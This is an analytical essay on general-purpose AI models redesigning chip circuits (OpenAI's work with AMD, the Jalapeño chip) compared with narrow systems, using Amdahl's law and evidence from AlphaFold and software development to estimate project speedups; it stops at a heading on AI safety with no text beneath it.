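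AlphaEvolve has worked on schedulers, circuits and geometry, and Google did not have to retrain it for each. Applying it to a new kind of problem means writing another evaluator, whereas AlphaTensor would need another game, probably another network, and a new round of training. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using the system on software that computes on encrypted data. The programmer supplies instructions, some starting code and a way of scoring the results.

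AlphaEvolve also fits the label "narrow AI" poorly because its ability depends on a general-purpose language model. FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve improves as its underlying model does. Each run applies a general system to a narrow task, and each new version of Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve on all its tasks at once.

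## 2026: general-purpose models take up chip design

In 2025 Google described only one circuit change made by AlphaEvolve. It removed some unneeded bits, which the synthesis software had also found by itself. General-purpose models went well beyond this in 2026. On 18 November OpenAI reported that its models had redesigned circuits in AMD's flagship GPU and in Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running AI models.

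### Changes that synthesis software rarely makes

A chip does long calculations in stages. At each tick of the clock, registers (rows of storage cells) save the results of one stage for the next. Every stage has to finish before the next tick, so the slowest one limits the clock speed. Synthesis software simplifies the logic within a stage but mostly leaves the registers and arithmetic units where the RTL puts them, whereas a model that rewrites the RTL can move them.

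*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products in a chain takes 15 additions, one after another. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 15 additions but only four steps.

The designer also has to decide where to put the registers. Each product needs 16 bits, and each round of additions halves the number of values but makes them one bit longer:

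| Position of the registers | Values to store | Storage cells |
|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 values of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first additions | 8 values of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second additions | 4 values of 18 bits | 72 |
| After the third additions | 2 values of 19 bits | 38 |

Moving the registers from the first position to the third saves 184 storage cells and the power needed to send them a clock signal. But the circuit then has to multiply and add twice before the next tick, which may be too slow.

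OpenAI's models made changes of this kind. They moved calculations between stages, reduced the data stored between them, and let different operations share hardware. If two adders are never used at the same time, one can replace both, but it needs extra gates to select its inputs and perhaps longer wires to reach them.

Many of Jalapeño's circuits use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. This limits how freely a model can rearrange the arithmetic, because changing the order of additions can change the answer even if every adder works perfectly. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

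### Checking a circuit whose timing has changed

One of the redesigned multipliers in Jalapeño produces its result after one clock cycle instead of two. A neighbouring circuit that still waits for the second cycle may read the wrong result, so the surrounding logic has to change too.

Pauses can cause errors that are harder to find. If a model removes a register between a sender and a receiver, the circuit still works as long as data flows steadily. But if the receiver pauses, the next number may overwrite one that the register would have held. A test that checks only sums and products would miss this error.

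An ordinary equivalence check compares the logic between matching registers, which does not work when the registers have moved or store their information differently. Engineers can use sequential equivalence checking instead. Take two circuits that count from 0 to 3 and start again. The first stores the count in two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The second uses four bits, only one of which is ever 1: 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The checker starts with both circuits at 0, matching 00 with 0001. It then shows two things:

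- Whenever the circuits are in matching states, they produce the same output.
- From any pair of matching states, the next tick takes them to another matching pair.

Together these prove that the circuits agree for any number of ticks. The proof also shows that the second circuit never reaches the other 12 of its 16 possible patterns, so a designer can remove any logic that deals with them. A large block may have too many states for the checker to finish in time, in which case engineers still do not know whether the change is safe.

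In the work with AMD, the models rewrote the RTL, and Synopsys tools measured the block's PPA and checked that each change preserved its behaviour. OpenAI has not said which equivalence checks it used or how many versions the models tried for each one that AMD accepted.

### What the percentages measure

The figures below come from OpenAI's post, as reported by 雷峰网 and by the Chinese news site Ifeng in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026).

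| Circuit | Reported gain | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | The best result on important blocks |
| AMD's next flagship CPU | Less than 10% better PPA | Important blocks |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less area | Standard cells in the whole unit |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less area | Standard cells in the whole unit |
| A multiplier in Jalapeño | About 15% less area, and one tick instead of two | Standard cells after synthesis |
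| An adder in Jalapeño | About 15% less area, still two ticks | Standard cells after synthesis |

The 14% is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not break it down into power, performance and area. It could describe a block that used 14% less power at the same speed and size, or perhaps one with smaller gains in all three. The figure applies to the redesigned blocks, not to AMD's whole GPU. If those blocks used a fifth of the GPU's power and each now used 14% less, the GPU's total power use would fall by less than 3%.

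The baseline was strong, though, because AMD's engineers had been improving this circuitry for years. 雷峰网 notes that gains of even 1% or 2% are expensive so late in a design's life. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture and has added others to the design files for later versions. AMD would be unlikely to risk a commercial chip on changes that had not passed its usual checks.

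OpenAI also says the work produced about a year's worth of ordinary design progress in less than five months, a step speedup of at least 2.4. This figure depends on an estimate of what AMD's engineers would have achieved without the models. A direct test would need a second team to improve the same blocks in the usual way, and OpenAI does not describe such a test.

Reducing the standard-cell area of a matrix unit in Jalapeño by 10% would leave room for about 11% more units in the same space (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). The gain may be smaller in practice. Standard-cell area does not include memories, and some of the saving can disappear during layout if the new circuit has longer wires or needs larger gates to drive them.

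According to 凤凰网, engineers confirmed the improvements while testing the first manufactured chips. Such tests can show that the redesigned circuits work, but the size of the saving remains an estimate because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño without the changes.

### Processors from a written description

OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are small 32-bit designs that use RISC-V, a free standard set of processor instructions. In one task, the models had to make the existing RTL faster. In the other, they received only a written specification and a template for the processor's connections, and had to write the RTL.

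A processor's speed depends on how much work it does per clock tick and how fast the clock runs. A simple processor that takes four ticks per instruction at 400 megahertz completes 100 million instructions a second. A redesign that averages 1.25 ticks at 300 megahertz completes 240 million, despite its slower clock. OpenAI measured the work done per tick by running programs that the models had not seen, and estimated the clock speed with Yosys, a free synthesis program. Designs scored zero if they failed the functional checks or were more than 16 times the size of the original.

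The test included 9,881 scored runs, with five models and various limits on how much text a model could process and produce. OpenAI compared the models at about 112,000 tokens per run. At that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, had the highest average score on both processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, when improving existing RTL. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version. When it started from a specification, it averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a scale that OpenAI adjusted to make results comparable.

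All five models scored higher when they started from a specification than when they improved the existing design. An existing processor restricts the designer because its control logic is built for a particular arrangement of stages, so changing one part may require changing many others. A model working from a specification can choose a faster arrangement from the start.

It could also leave out features of the original processors that the specification did not require, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, so part of the advantage may come from building a simpler machine. The generous size limit makes the test even less like commercial work. A processor ten times as large as PicoRV32 could score well, while AMD would reject most ideas that made a block even slightly larger without a matching gain. Because OpenAI estimated the clock speed before layout, long wires could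 make some of the winning designs slower than estimated.

Average scores may understate how useful the models are to an engineer with a reliable checker. If a fifth of a model's designs fail and score zero while the rest average 0.9, the overall average is 0.72, but the engineer can discard the failures and pick the best of the others. A model's reliability matters much more for blocks that are too complicated to check fully.

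### Jalapeño's nine months, or sixteen

OpenAI announced its Jalapeño chip in June 2026 with Broadcom, a large chip company that helped build it. The companies said the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which they believe is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its kind. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) give about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI started hiring the team.

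The nine-month and 16-month figures are compatible. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024, so 16 months later would be autumn 2025. Nine months before that is early 2025, about when OpenAI began using its models on the design. The nine months therefore seem to leave out roughly seven months of hiring engineers and some early work. Other chip companies usually start with a team in place, so nine months may be the fairer figure for comparing design stages, as long as the figures for other projects also exclude early planning.

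The project was also far from finished at tape-out. The announcement's summary describes the nine months as "from design to production", but in June 2026 the chips were still samples running in a laboratory. As of August, OpenAI planned to start using them in its data centres by the end of the year. The whole project would then have taken about 30 months, counting from the middle of 2024.

*'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026), an article about an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, reports that the company cut typical development timelines in half. If the stage from design to tape-out took nine months instead of 18 and everything else took the same time, a 39-month project would take 30 months. The speedup would be 1.3 for the whole project, compared with 2 for that stage.

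It is hard to know how much of even this gain came from AI. OpenAI's announcement also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between hardware designers and software developers. SemiAnalysis treats the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but adds that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made practical design choices and had an excellent team. All About Circuits reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the extent to which the models shortened the work "was very surprising to us". Brockman has an interest in the claim, and his remark doesn't measure how much time the models saved.

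The dates also limit what the models could have contributed. GPT-6.2 Astra and the other models in the November tests appeared long after tape-out. In early 2025 OpenAI was using a much weaker model, which 雷峰网 identifies as o3-mini and 凤凰网 as GPT-4o. Either weak models were already very useful to skilled chip designers, or the nine-month schedule was mostly due to other causes. Jalapeño's successors should help show which. OpenAI says the second generation is well into development, and its designers can use much better models. The designers will also have more experience and an earlier chip to build on, so a faster schedule would not be entirely due to AI.

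### What engineers did and what the models did

OpenAI's engineers decided what kind of chip to build. Ho said in the June announcement that the team had organised the chip around the calculations, data movement and usage patterns that matter most for large language models. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, while Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) likewise credits OpenAI with the core design and Broadcom with the connections and some other areas.

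The models worked on narrower problems within this plan. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the team explore different ways to build parts of the chip, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and improved the arithmetic circuits. These improvements let the team fit more computing power onto the chip without missing its schedule.

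On three publicly available language models, the finished Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. These ratios use each chip's official power rating, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips, and exclude the power used by other equipment. SemiAnalysis, whose public benchmark OpenAI used, visited OpenAI's laboratories and tested the chip. The fast schedule evidently did not ruin the design. A 10% smaller matrix unit can explain only a small part of the lead, and the engineers' choice of architecture probably explains much more.

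AI has taken on a larger share of the programming since the chips came back from the factory. Every new family of language models needs its own kernels. The team used Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and a GPT-Astra model to reach high performance within two months on three language models it had not planned for. For selected parts of one of them, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. If such parts took half of the running time, a speedup of 1.8 would make the whole model about 1.3 times as fast.

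Two architects designed Redwood, a much smaller project from Architect Labs, in under two weeks. The design runs on a reprogrammable chip, whose ready-made logic engineers can connect in different ways. Running it there can show that it carries out its instructions correctly, but the power and speed of a manufactured version depend on the layout and the factory's process, so Redwood's figures for manufactured silicon are projections. The two weeks are not comparable to Jalapeño's nine months, because that project ended with a layout ready for manufacture.

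### A general model trained to run design tools

The next step is to let a model run the design software itself. OpenAI and Synopsys are building GPT-Synopsys for this purpose, as Uko reported in October 2026. 雷峰网 describes a model that would take on tasks that now fill much of a chip engineer's day. It would run the tools, read the long reports on timing, area and verification, and propose another version of the circuit.

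Such a model could waste a lot of computing time. Suppose it proposes 1,000 versions of a block, and each takes half an hour to check and synthesise and ten hours to lay out fully. Laying out all of them would take 10,000 hours. If the model uses the early results to choose the best 20, the checks take 500 hours and the layouts 200. However, the early results do not include the effects of the final wiring, so the model may discard the version that would have turned out best. AlphaChip's proxy cost has the same weakness. A good engineer learns from a few disappointing layouts which kinds of change won't work, and GPT-Synopsys will need to do the same to save much time.

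Training may be difficult because engineers never write down much of what they know. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, discusses this problem in Software Engineering Daily's *Chip Design in the AI Era with Thomas Andersen*. A timing report shows which signal arrived late, but it rarely records why an experienced engineer moved one memory instead of rewriting the logic. Synopsys can supply some of the missing knowledge because it makes the tools and knows their commands and reports in detail. Nvidia's ChipNeMo gained most from this kind of information.

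Although its job will be narrow, GPT-Synopsys will probably keep much of the general ability of OpenAI's other models.

### Are narrow systems on the way out?

The first argument for general-purpose models is their flexibility. PrefixRL needed half a million training turns to learn to design 64-bit adders, and it cannot design anything else. OpenAI's models redesigned adders, multipliers, number converters and some of the circuits inside Jalapeño's matrix unit, and wrote whole processors in the RISC-V tests. With specialised systems, a company would have to build and train a separate one for each of these jobs, which for most blocks on a chip would cost more than it saved.

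Chip companies, like users of AlphaEvolve, also benefit from each better general model without doing any work. Because the models write ordinary RTL, engineers can read a proposed change, test it with their usual tools and reject it.

Secrecy was one of Nvidia's reasons for building ChipNeMo. AMD's involvement weakens that argument, because AMD let an outside company's models work on the circuitry of its most important GPU. Other chip companies may be more cautious.

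The models in the AMD project depended on specialised programs at nearly every step. The models wrote the changes, but Synopsys tools determined whether each change was correct and how much power or space it saved. A language model's judgement cannot replace a proof that two circuits behave identically, or a calculation of power consumption based on the factory's data. Most of these tools use conventional algorithms and would not count as AI. They will remain necessary however good language models become, although the models may help to write better ones.

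Some jobs also produce too much data for a language model to handle efficiently. MemPool Group, the largest open design in the tests of AlphaChip, has more than 2.5 million standard cells. If a model needed ten tokens to write each cell's position, a single layout would take 25 million tokens, over 200 times the allowance in OpenAI's processor tests. An analytical placer updates those positions many times per run. A general model is far better used to adjust the placer's settings or improve its code than to place the cells itself.

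The same is true of jobs that must be done thousands of times. NVCell can lay out most of a cell library overnight on one GPU. When Nvidia used GPT-3.5 to help with difficult cells, a specialised program still did the layout. A general model could take over more of this work, but it would have to beat a program that is already fast and needs little computing power.

The main tests of 2026 do not directly compare general-purpose models with specialised systems, so they do not show where each is better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a new SemiAnalysis benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 fields, one of which is chip design. The benchmark ranks recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall. It does not show whether any of them would beat PrefixRL at designing an adder or AlphaChip at placing macros. If the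 tasks are evenly divided, each field has only about 19, too few to detect small differences between models.

Comparing published percentages doesn't settle the matter either, because the circuits and baselines differ. OpenAI's models made a floating-point adder about 15% smaller, while PrefixRL made an ordinary 64-bit adder up to 25% smaller. PrefixRL also learned from far more attempts than most engineers could run, and OpenAI has not published how many attempts its models had.

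The evidence so far suggests that general models are most likely to replace narrow learning systems that choose designs other software can quickly check. General models can now make many of those choices without new training for each circuit. They are less likely to replace narrow systems whose advantage is fast calculation with little computing power, such as those that place millions of cells or predict the pressure at every point on a car. By proposing more designs, general models may even increase demand for these systems, because each design needs another simulation, layout or check.

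## How much a faster step speeds up a whole project

Narrow systems and general-purpose models both speed up particular steps of an engineering project. How much sooner the project finishes depends on how much of the project's time those steps took and on what people do with the time they save.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The formula that bears his name works for any project whose steps follow one another:

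S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- S is the project speedup, the old total time divided by the new one.
- p is the share of the old total that the faster step took up, from 0 to 1.
- s is the step speedup.

If the whole project originally took 1 unit of time, the step took p of it and now takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speedup S is 1 divided by that total. If a step took a tenth of the project's time and now runs ten times as fast, the new total is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, so S is about 1.10.

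| Share of the project (p) | S if the step is twice as fast | S if it is ten times as fast | S if it is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1.008 | 1.015 | 1.016 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

No tool can push S above 1/(1 − p), the figure in the last column.

The formula also works for labour. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia used to spend 80 person-months moving its cell library to a new manufacturing process. In a hypothetical chip project of 5,000 person-months, that job has p = 80/5,000 = 0.016. A program that eliminated this work would give S = 1/0.984 ≈ 1.016 and save 1.6% of the project's labour. Most of that saving would come from the first tenfold reduction in the work, which saves 72 person-months. The second saves 7.2 and the third 0.72.

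The step speedup, s, should account for any new work the tool creates. If a program does in one day what took an engineer ten, but someone then needs three days to check the result, s is 10/4 = 2.5.

### Labour and the calendar

A small job can hold up a large project. Suppose that the 5,000 person-months are spread over 36 months, which makes an average team of about 140, and that eight of these people spend ten months on the cell library. The time saved by finishing the library overnight depends on what everyone else can do meanwhile:

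- If nobody can start until the library is ready, the project shrinks from 36 months to 26, a project speedup of 1.38.
- If the other engineers have seven months of RTL to write first, they wait only three months for the library. Removing that wait gives 36/33, or 1.09.
- If they have a year of RTL to write, the library is ready before anyone needs it, and finishing it sooner saves no time.

The labour saving is 1.6% in all three cases. Real projects probably resemble the last two more than the first, because engineers can write and simulate RTL without a cell library but need one for synthesis.

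The critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before it. Speeding up a task on this path shortens the project only until another chain becomes the longest. Amdahl's law doesn't account for chains that run in parallel. With p = 10/36 and a near-instant step, it gives a speedup of 1.38 in all three cases, which is right only for the first.

### When engineers use the time to try more designs

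Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. But engineers who can produce a layout in one day instead of ten may spend the ten days producing ten layouts. The project then takes as long as before, so the overall speedup, S, is 1, and the benefit is a better chip.

If layout quality varies at random with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of ten layouts will be about 4.6% better than the average. The best of 100 will be about 7.5% better, so the next 90 attempts add less than the first ten did.

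PrefixRL is an extreme case. There was almost no time for it to save, so its whole benefit was better adders, which the formula does not measure.

Quick results can also save work elsewhere in the project. An engineer who learns within a day that a block's wires will not fit can change the RTL while that is still easy. If the answer takes a month, other people may have built on the faulty code by then. The formula includes their rework in the 1 − p that stays the same, so it can understate the gain. It can also overstate the gain, because engineers have to check the extra designs.

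### Where chip engineers' time goes

A 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group found that verification takes up about half of project time, so making everything else instant would at most double a project's speed. AlphaChip, NVCell and PrefixRL all apply to the other half. Doubling the speed of verification would make the whole project 1.33 times as fast, while eliminating a step that takes a fifth of the time would make it 1.25 times as fast.

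Design engineers do much of this checking. In the 2020 edition of the survey, they spent 53% of their time on design and 47% on verification, according to Siemens. Engineers who do only verification often outnumber them. The chip industry website SemiWiki reported from an earlier edition that processor projects have about five verification engineers for every designer.

The same article put debugging (finding out why a test failed and fixing the cause) at 47% of verification time. If that is still true, debugging takes about 0.47 × 0.5 = 23.5% of a project, and a tool that halved it would give a speedup of about 1.13. This estimate is rough because it combines different editions and treats shares of people's time as shares of the schedule. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, wrote of the 2022 results that debugging is unpredictable and varies greatly between projects.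 This makes it hard to plan for, so even a tool that only made debugging more predictable would help.

Verification also affects how many times a company has to manufacture the chip. The share of chip projects reporting success with their first version fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026, a drop too large to put down to chance. If all 320 participants from chip projects answered the question, about 16 reported success, whereas about 46 would have at the 2024 rate. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) had already called the 2024 figure the lowest in two decades.

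Siemens recruited participants the same way in both years, so this comparison is more reliable than one with earlier editions, but a different mix of projects could still explain part of the drop. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits when chip companies worry about errors. It does not claim to know what caused the drop. It writes that logic errors remain a major reason for making another version of a chip, and that respondents also blamed firmware (the software built into a chip), security, power and timing.

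Some of these faults appear only when the parts run together. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which every block is correct and the software starts up in emulation, but the product still fails under real operating conditions. Checking single blocks faster would not find such faults. A program that found them before tape-out could save far more than checking time, because each extra version of the chip has to be manufactured again.

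### Months in the factory

Design tools don't shorten manufacturing. The electronics trade association ECIA says manufacturing takes from 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the chip, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Newer processes take longer because they have more steps. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, needed about three months to process a wafer in its 5 nm generation and much longer at 3 nm.

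If a chip needs 18 months of design and six months of manufacture, assembly and testing, using AI to halve the design time cuts the total from 24 months to 15, a project speedup of 1.6. If the first version has a fault that takes two months to fix and another six to manufacture and test again, the totals become 32 and 23 months, and the speedup falls to 1.39. Avoiding the second version would save eight months, almost as much as the nine saved by halving the design time.

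Factories also limit how soon a fast design becomes useful. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, was due to enter service about a year after tape-out.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

Even if a tool speeds up every project in a field, the field may not advance faster, because its problems may be getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They defined

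research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers.

They used a constant growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years with continuous compounding. They calculated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it accounts for spending on laboratories and machines as well as salaries.

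Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, dropping 6.8% a year and halving about every ten years.

The 18-fold increase depends on which spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the increase was eightfold. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel was a young company in 1971 with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its growth is a poor guide to the whole industry's.

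If research productivity falls 6.8% a year, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would make up for about ten years of decline. A tool that saved 1.6% of the work on every project would make up for less than three months. The number of researchers had to rise 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, even though chip engineers went from drawing layouts by hand to generating them with software over that period. Without that software, the number would probably have risen further.

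The estimate is less informative about layout or circuit design than about manufacturing, which is the main factor in how many transistors fit on a chip. A better adder can make a chip faster or more efficient without adding transistors, and the transistor count would not reflect that improvement.

### What AlphaFold did to structural biology

Biology is a better test of how a field changes when one step comes to take almost no time or money. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, a narrow AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program with 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it released predictions for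 more than 200 million proteins.

In *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) examined what happened to the output of researchers who built on AlphaFold. They assembled 5 million papers, patents and protein structures, and used citations to find the scientists whose work drew on AlphaFold's main papers. They compared these scientists with others in structural biology whose work drew on neither AlphaFold nor any other major recent method. They also measured the effect of three kinds of rival advance: other AI systems for predicting proteins, prediction methods without AI, and other new techniques in the field. To make the comparison fairer, they matched researchers with similar records before adoption and followed the changes afterwards.

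Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than the comparison group, a larger increase than with any of the rival methods. But they published only 2.5% more papers. Laboratories published 5.1% more, but that result was only marginally significant. Adopters of the rival methods mostly had similar gains in papers.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that they cannot establish cause and effect. Scientists with more money or ambition may have adopted AlphaFold sooner and might have solved more structures anyway. A citation also does not prove that a scientist used the program regularly. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the study, though it describes its work as independent.

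Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted experimental structures across the whole field using the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have to deposit a structure before publishing it. After removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, they had 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after July 2021. It did not fall, although AlphaFold might have made many experiments unnecessary, and it did not rise by anything like 45%.

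Both results can be correct. The scientists who adopted AlphaFold might have solved more structures even without it, or other scientists may have solved fewer while the adopters solved more. In either case, the increase among adopters is a poor guide to how much the whole field gained.

AlphaFold did make one step of the work easier. In the most common type of experiment, scientists grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no close relative with a known structure. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, because predicted structures could serve as the starting point. But scientists still had to grow the crystals and take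 them to an X-ray facility, which may be why the total number of structures stayed about the same.

Hill and Stein then looked at other research on proteins, such as what they do and how they are involved in disease. Only about 8% of the proteins in their main database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for these, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group and measured how fast papers about the other 92% grew relative to papers about them. For example, if papers about the comparison group rise from 100 to 110 and papers about the other proteins rise from 10 to 13.2, the growth factors are 1.10 and 1.32, so the other proteins have gained 20% relative to the comparison group.

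The actual relative gain was 16–25%, and it was larger towards the end of the period in 2024. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, was studying how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. AlphaFold's structure for Tmem81, a little-known protein, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form the part that the egg recognises, and experiments confirmed this. However, a relative gain does not show that total research increased, because some scientists may have switched from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones.

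This change had not reached drug development by 2024. Early in the search for a drug, researchers test whether small molecules stick to a protein. Hill and Stein found no increase in such tests on the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. Their estimate is imprecise, and it leaves out the many tests that drug companies never publish. Three years may also be too short for an effect to appear, since scientists usually have to understand what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug that acts on it.

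### The materials study that MIT disowned

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has said it no longer stands behind a study of an industrial laboratory that, for a few months, seemed to offer much stronger evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, posted the paper, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", in November 2024. He reported that researchers at a large materials-science laboratory discovered significantly more materials after the laboratory introduced an AI tool, according to The Wall Street Journal's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, championed the work.

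In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT also said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had asked for the paper to be withdrawn and that the student had left. Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns with the university, said that nobody should rely on the findings.

MIT kept the details of its review confidential, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong with the data. Neither the paper's results nor their loss is evidence about whether AI speeds up materials research. Most engineering takes place inside companies, and researchers have lost a rare account of how a tool changed discovery in one. Acemoglu and Autor noted that other researchers had already discussed the paper extensively, so articles from late 2024 and early 2025 that predict large gains for science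 may rely on it.

### More code, but not as many more releases

Software development has much better data, because programmers leave a public record of each stage of their work. The AI tools here are general-purpose models rather than narrow AI, but the problem of getting from a faster step to a finished product is the same. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

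Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. The earlier date matters because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also tested the method on coding tools that don't use AI.

The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a finished version for users.

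| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Some of the difference may come from what the measures count. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since a tool can write 100 lines where ten would do, and a release with twice as many new features still counts as one release. But Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces. Most had more new apps, but the study found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

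Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this work, which measures how well one can replace the other, is 0.25. At 0, the two are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

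An invented example with a single stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let x be the amount of code and h the human effort spent on reviewing it, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, the standard formula gives

output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Tripling the code while the reviewing effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by just 26%. But if the company triples the code and also moves enough people from writing to reviewing to increase h by half, output rises by 82%.

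Chip design probably has tighter bottlenecks than software. A programmer can release a flawed program and correct it the next day, but a chip company has to check a design much more thoroughly before sending it to the factory (tape-out), and then wait months for the chips.

### Bottlenecks or reorganisation

Bottlenecks may cap the gain from a faster step. Verification, review or manufacturing would then soon limit the speed of the whole project after a company speeds up placement or coding, and further improvements to the faster step would hardly matter. Alternatively, early results may understate the eventual gain because people have not yet reorganised their work around the faster step. Companies may need years to move staff into verification, redesign their schedules and learn which new projects have become worthwhile.

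So far, bottlenecks explain the amount of finished work better than reorganisation does. Releases rose much less than commits, and the number of protein structures hardly changed. Reorganisation better explains what people chose to work on, since biologists turned to proteins they had neglected. A count of structures doesn't capture that change, even if the new proteins turn out to be more important. All these studies cover only the first few years of a new tool, when a slow reorganisation would look much like a permanent bottleneck.

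Chip companies already have most of the records that could show how much a faster step speeds up a whole chip project. They know when each stage of each project started and finished, who worked on it, how many layouts they tried, how many versions they manufactured and how good the final chip was. The best test would be to give a tool to some randomly chosen teams one chip generation earlier than the others, then track all the teams for several generations.

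Amdahl's law gives a benchmark for such a test. If a tool eliminates a step that took 10% of the critical path and the rest of the work stays the same, the project should speed up by a factor of at most 1.11. A speedup that stayed near 1.11 in every generation would support the bottleneck explanation. If it rose to 1.3 while the late-starting teams stayed at their old pace, that would mean the early teams had changed how they did the rest of the work. The test would also have to compare the finished chips, because some teams might use the saved time to improve power, performance or area instead of finishing sooner.

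In biology, researchers could extend Hill and Stein's comparison beyond 2024 to see whether drug tests on the newly revealed proteins increase. For software, they could repeat the study of GitHub each year to see whether releases catch up with commits. If releases did catch up, companies might have reorganised their staff, or AI might have taken over the reviewing as well. Records of whether a person or a program approved each change would help to distinguish these explanations.

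## Whether faster chip design speeds up AI, and what that means for safety

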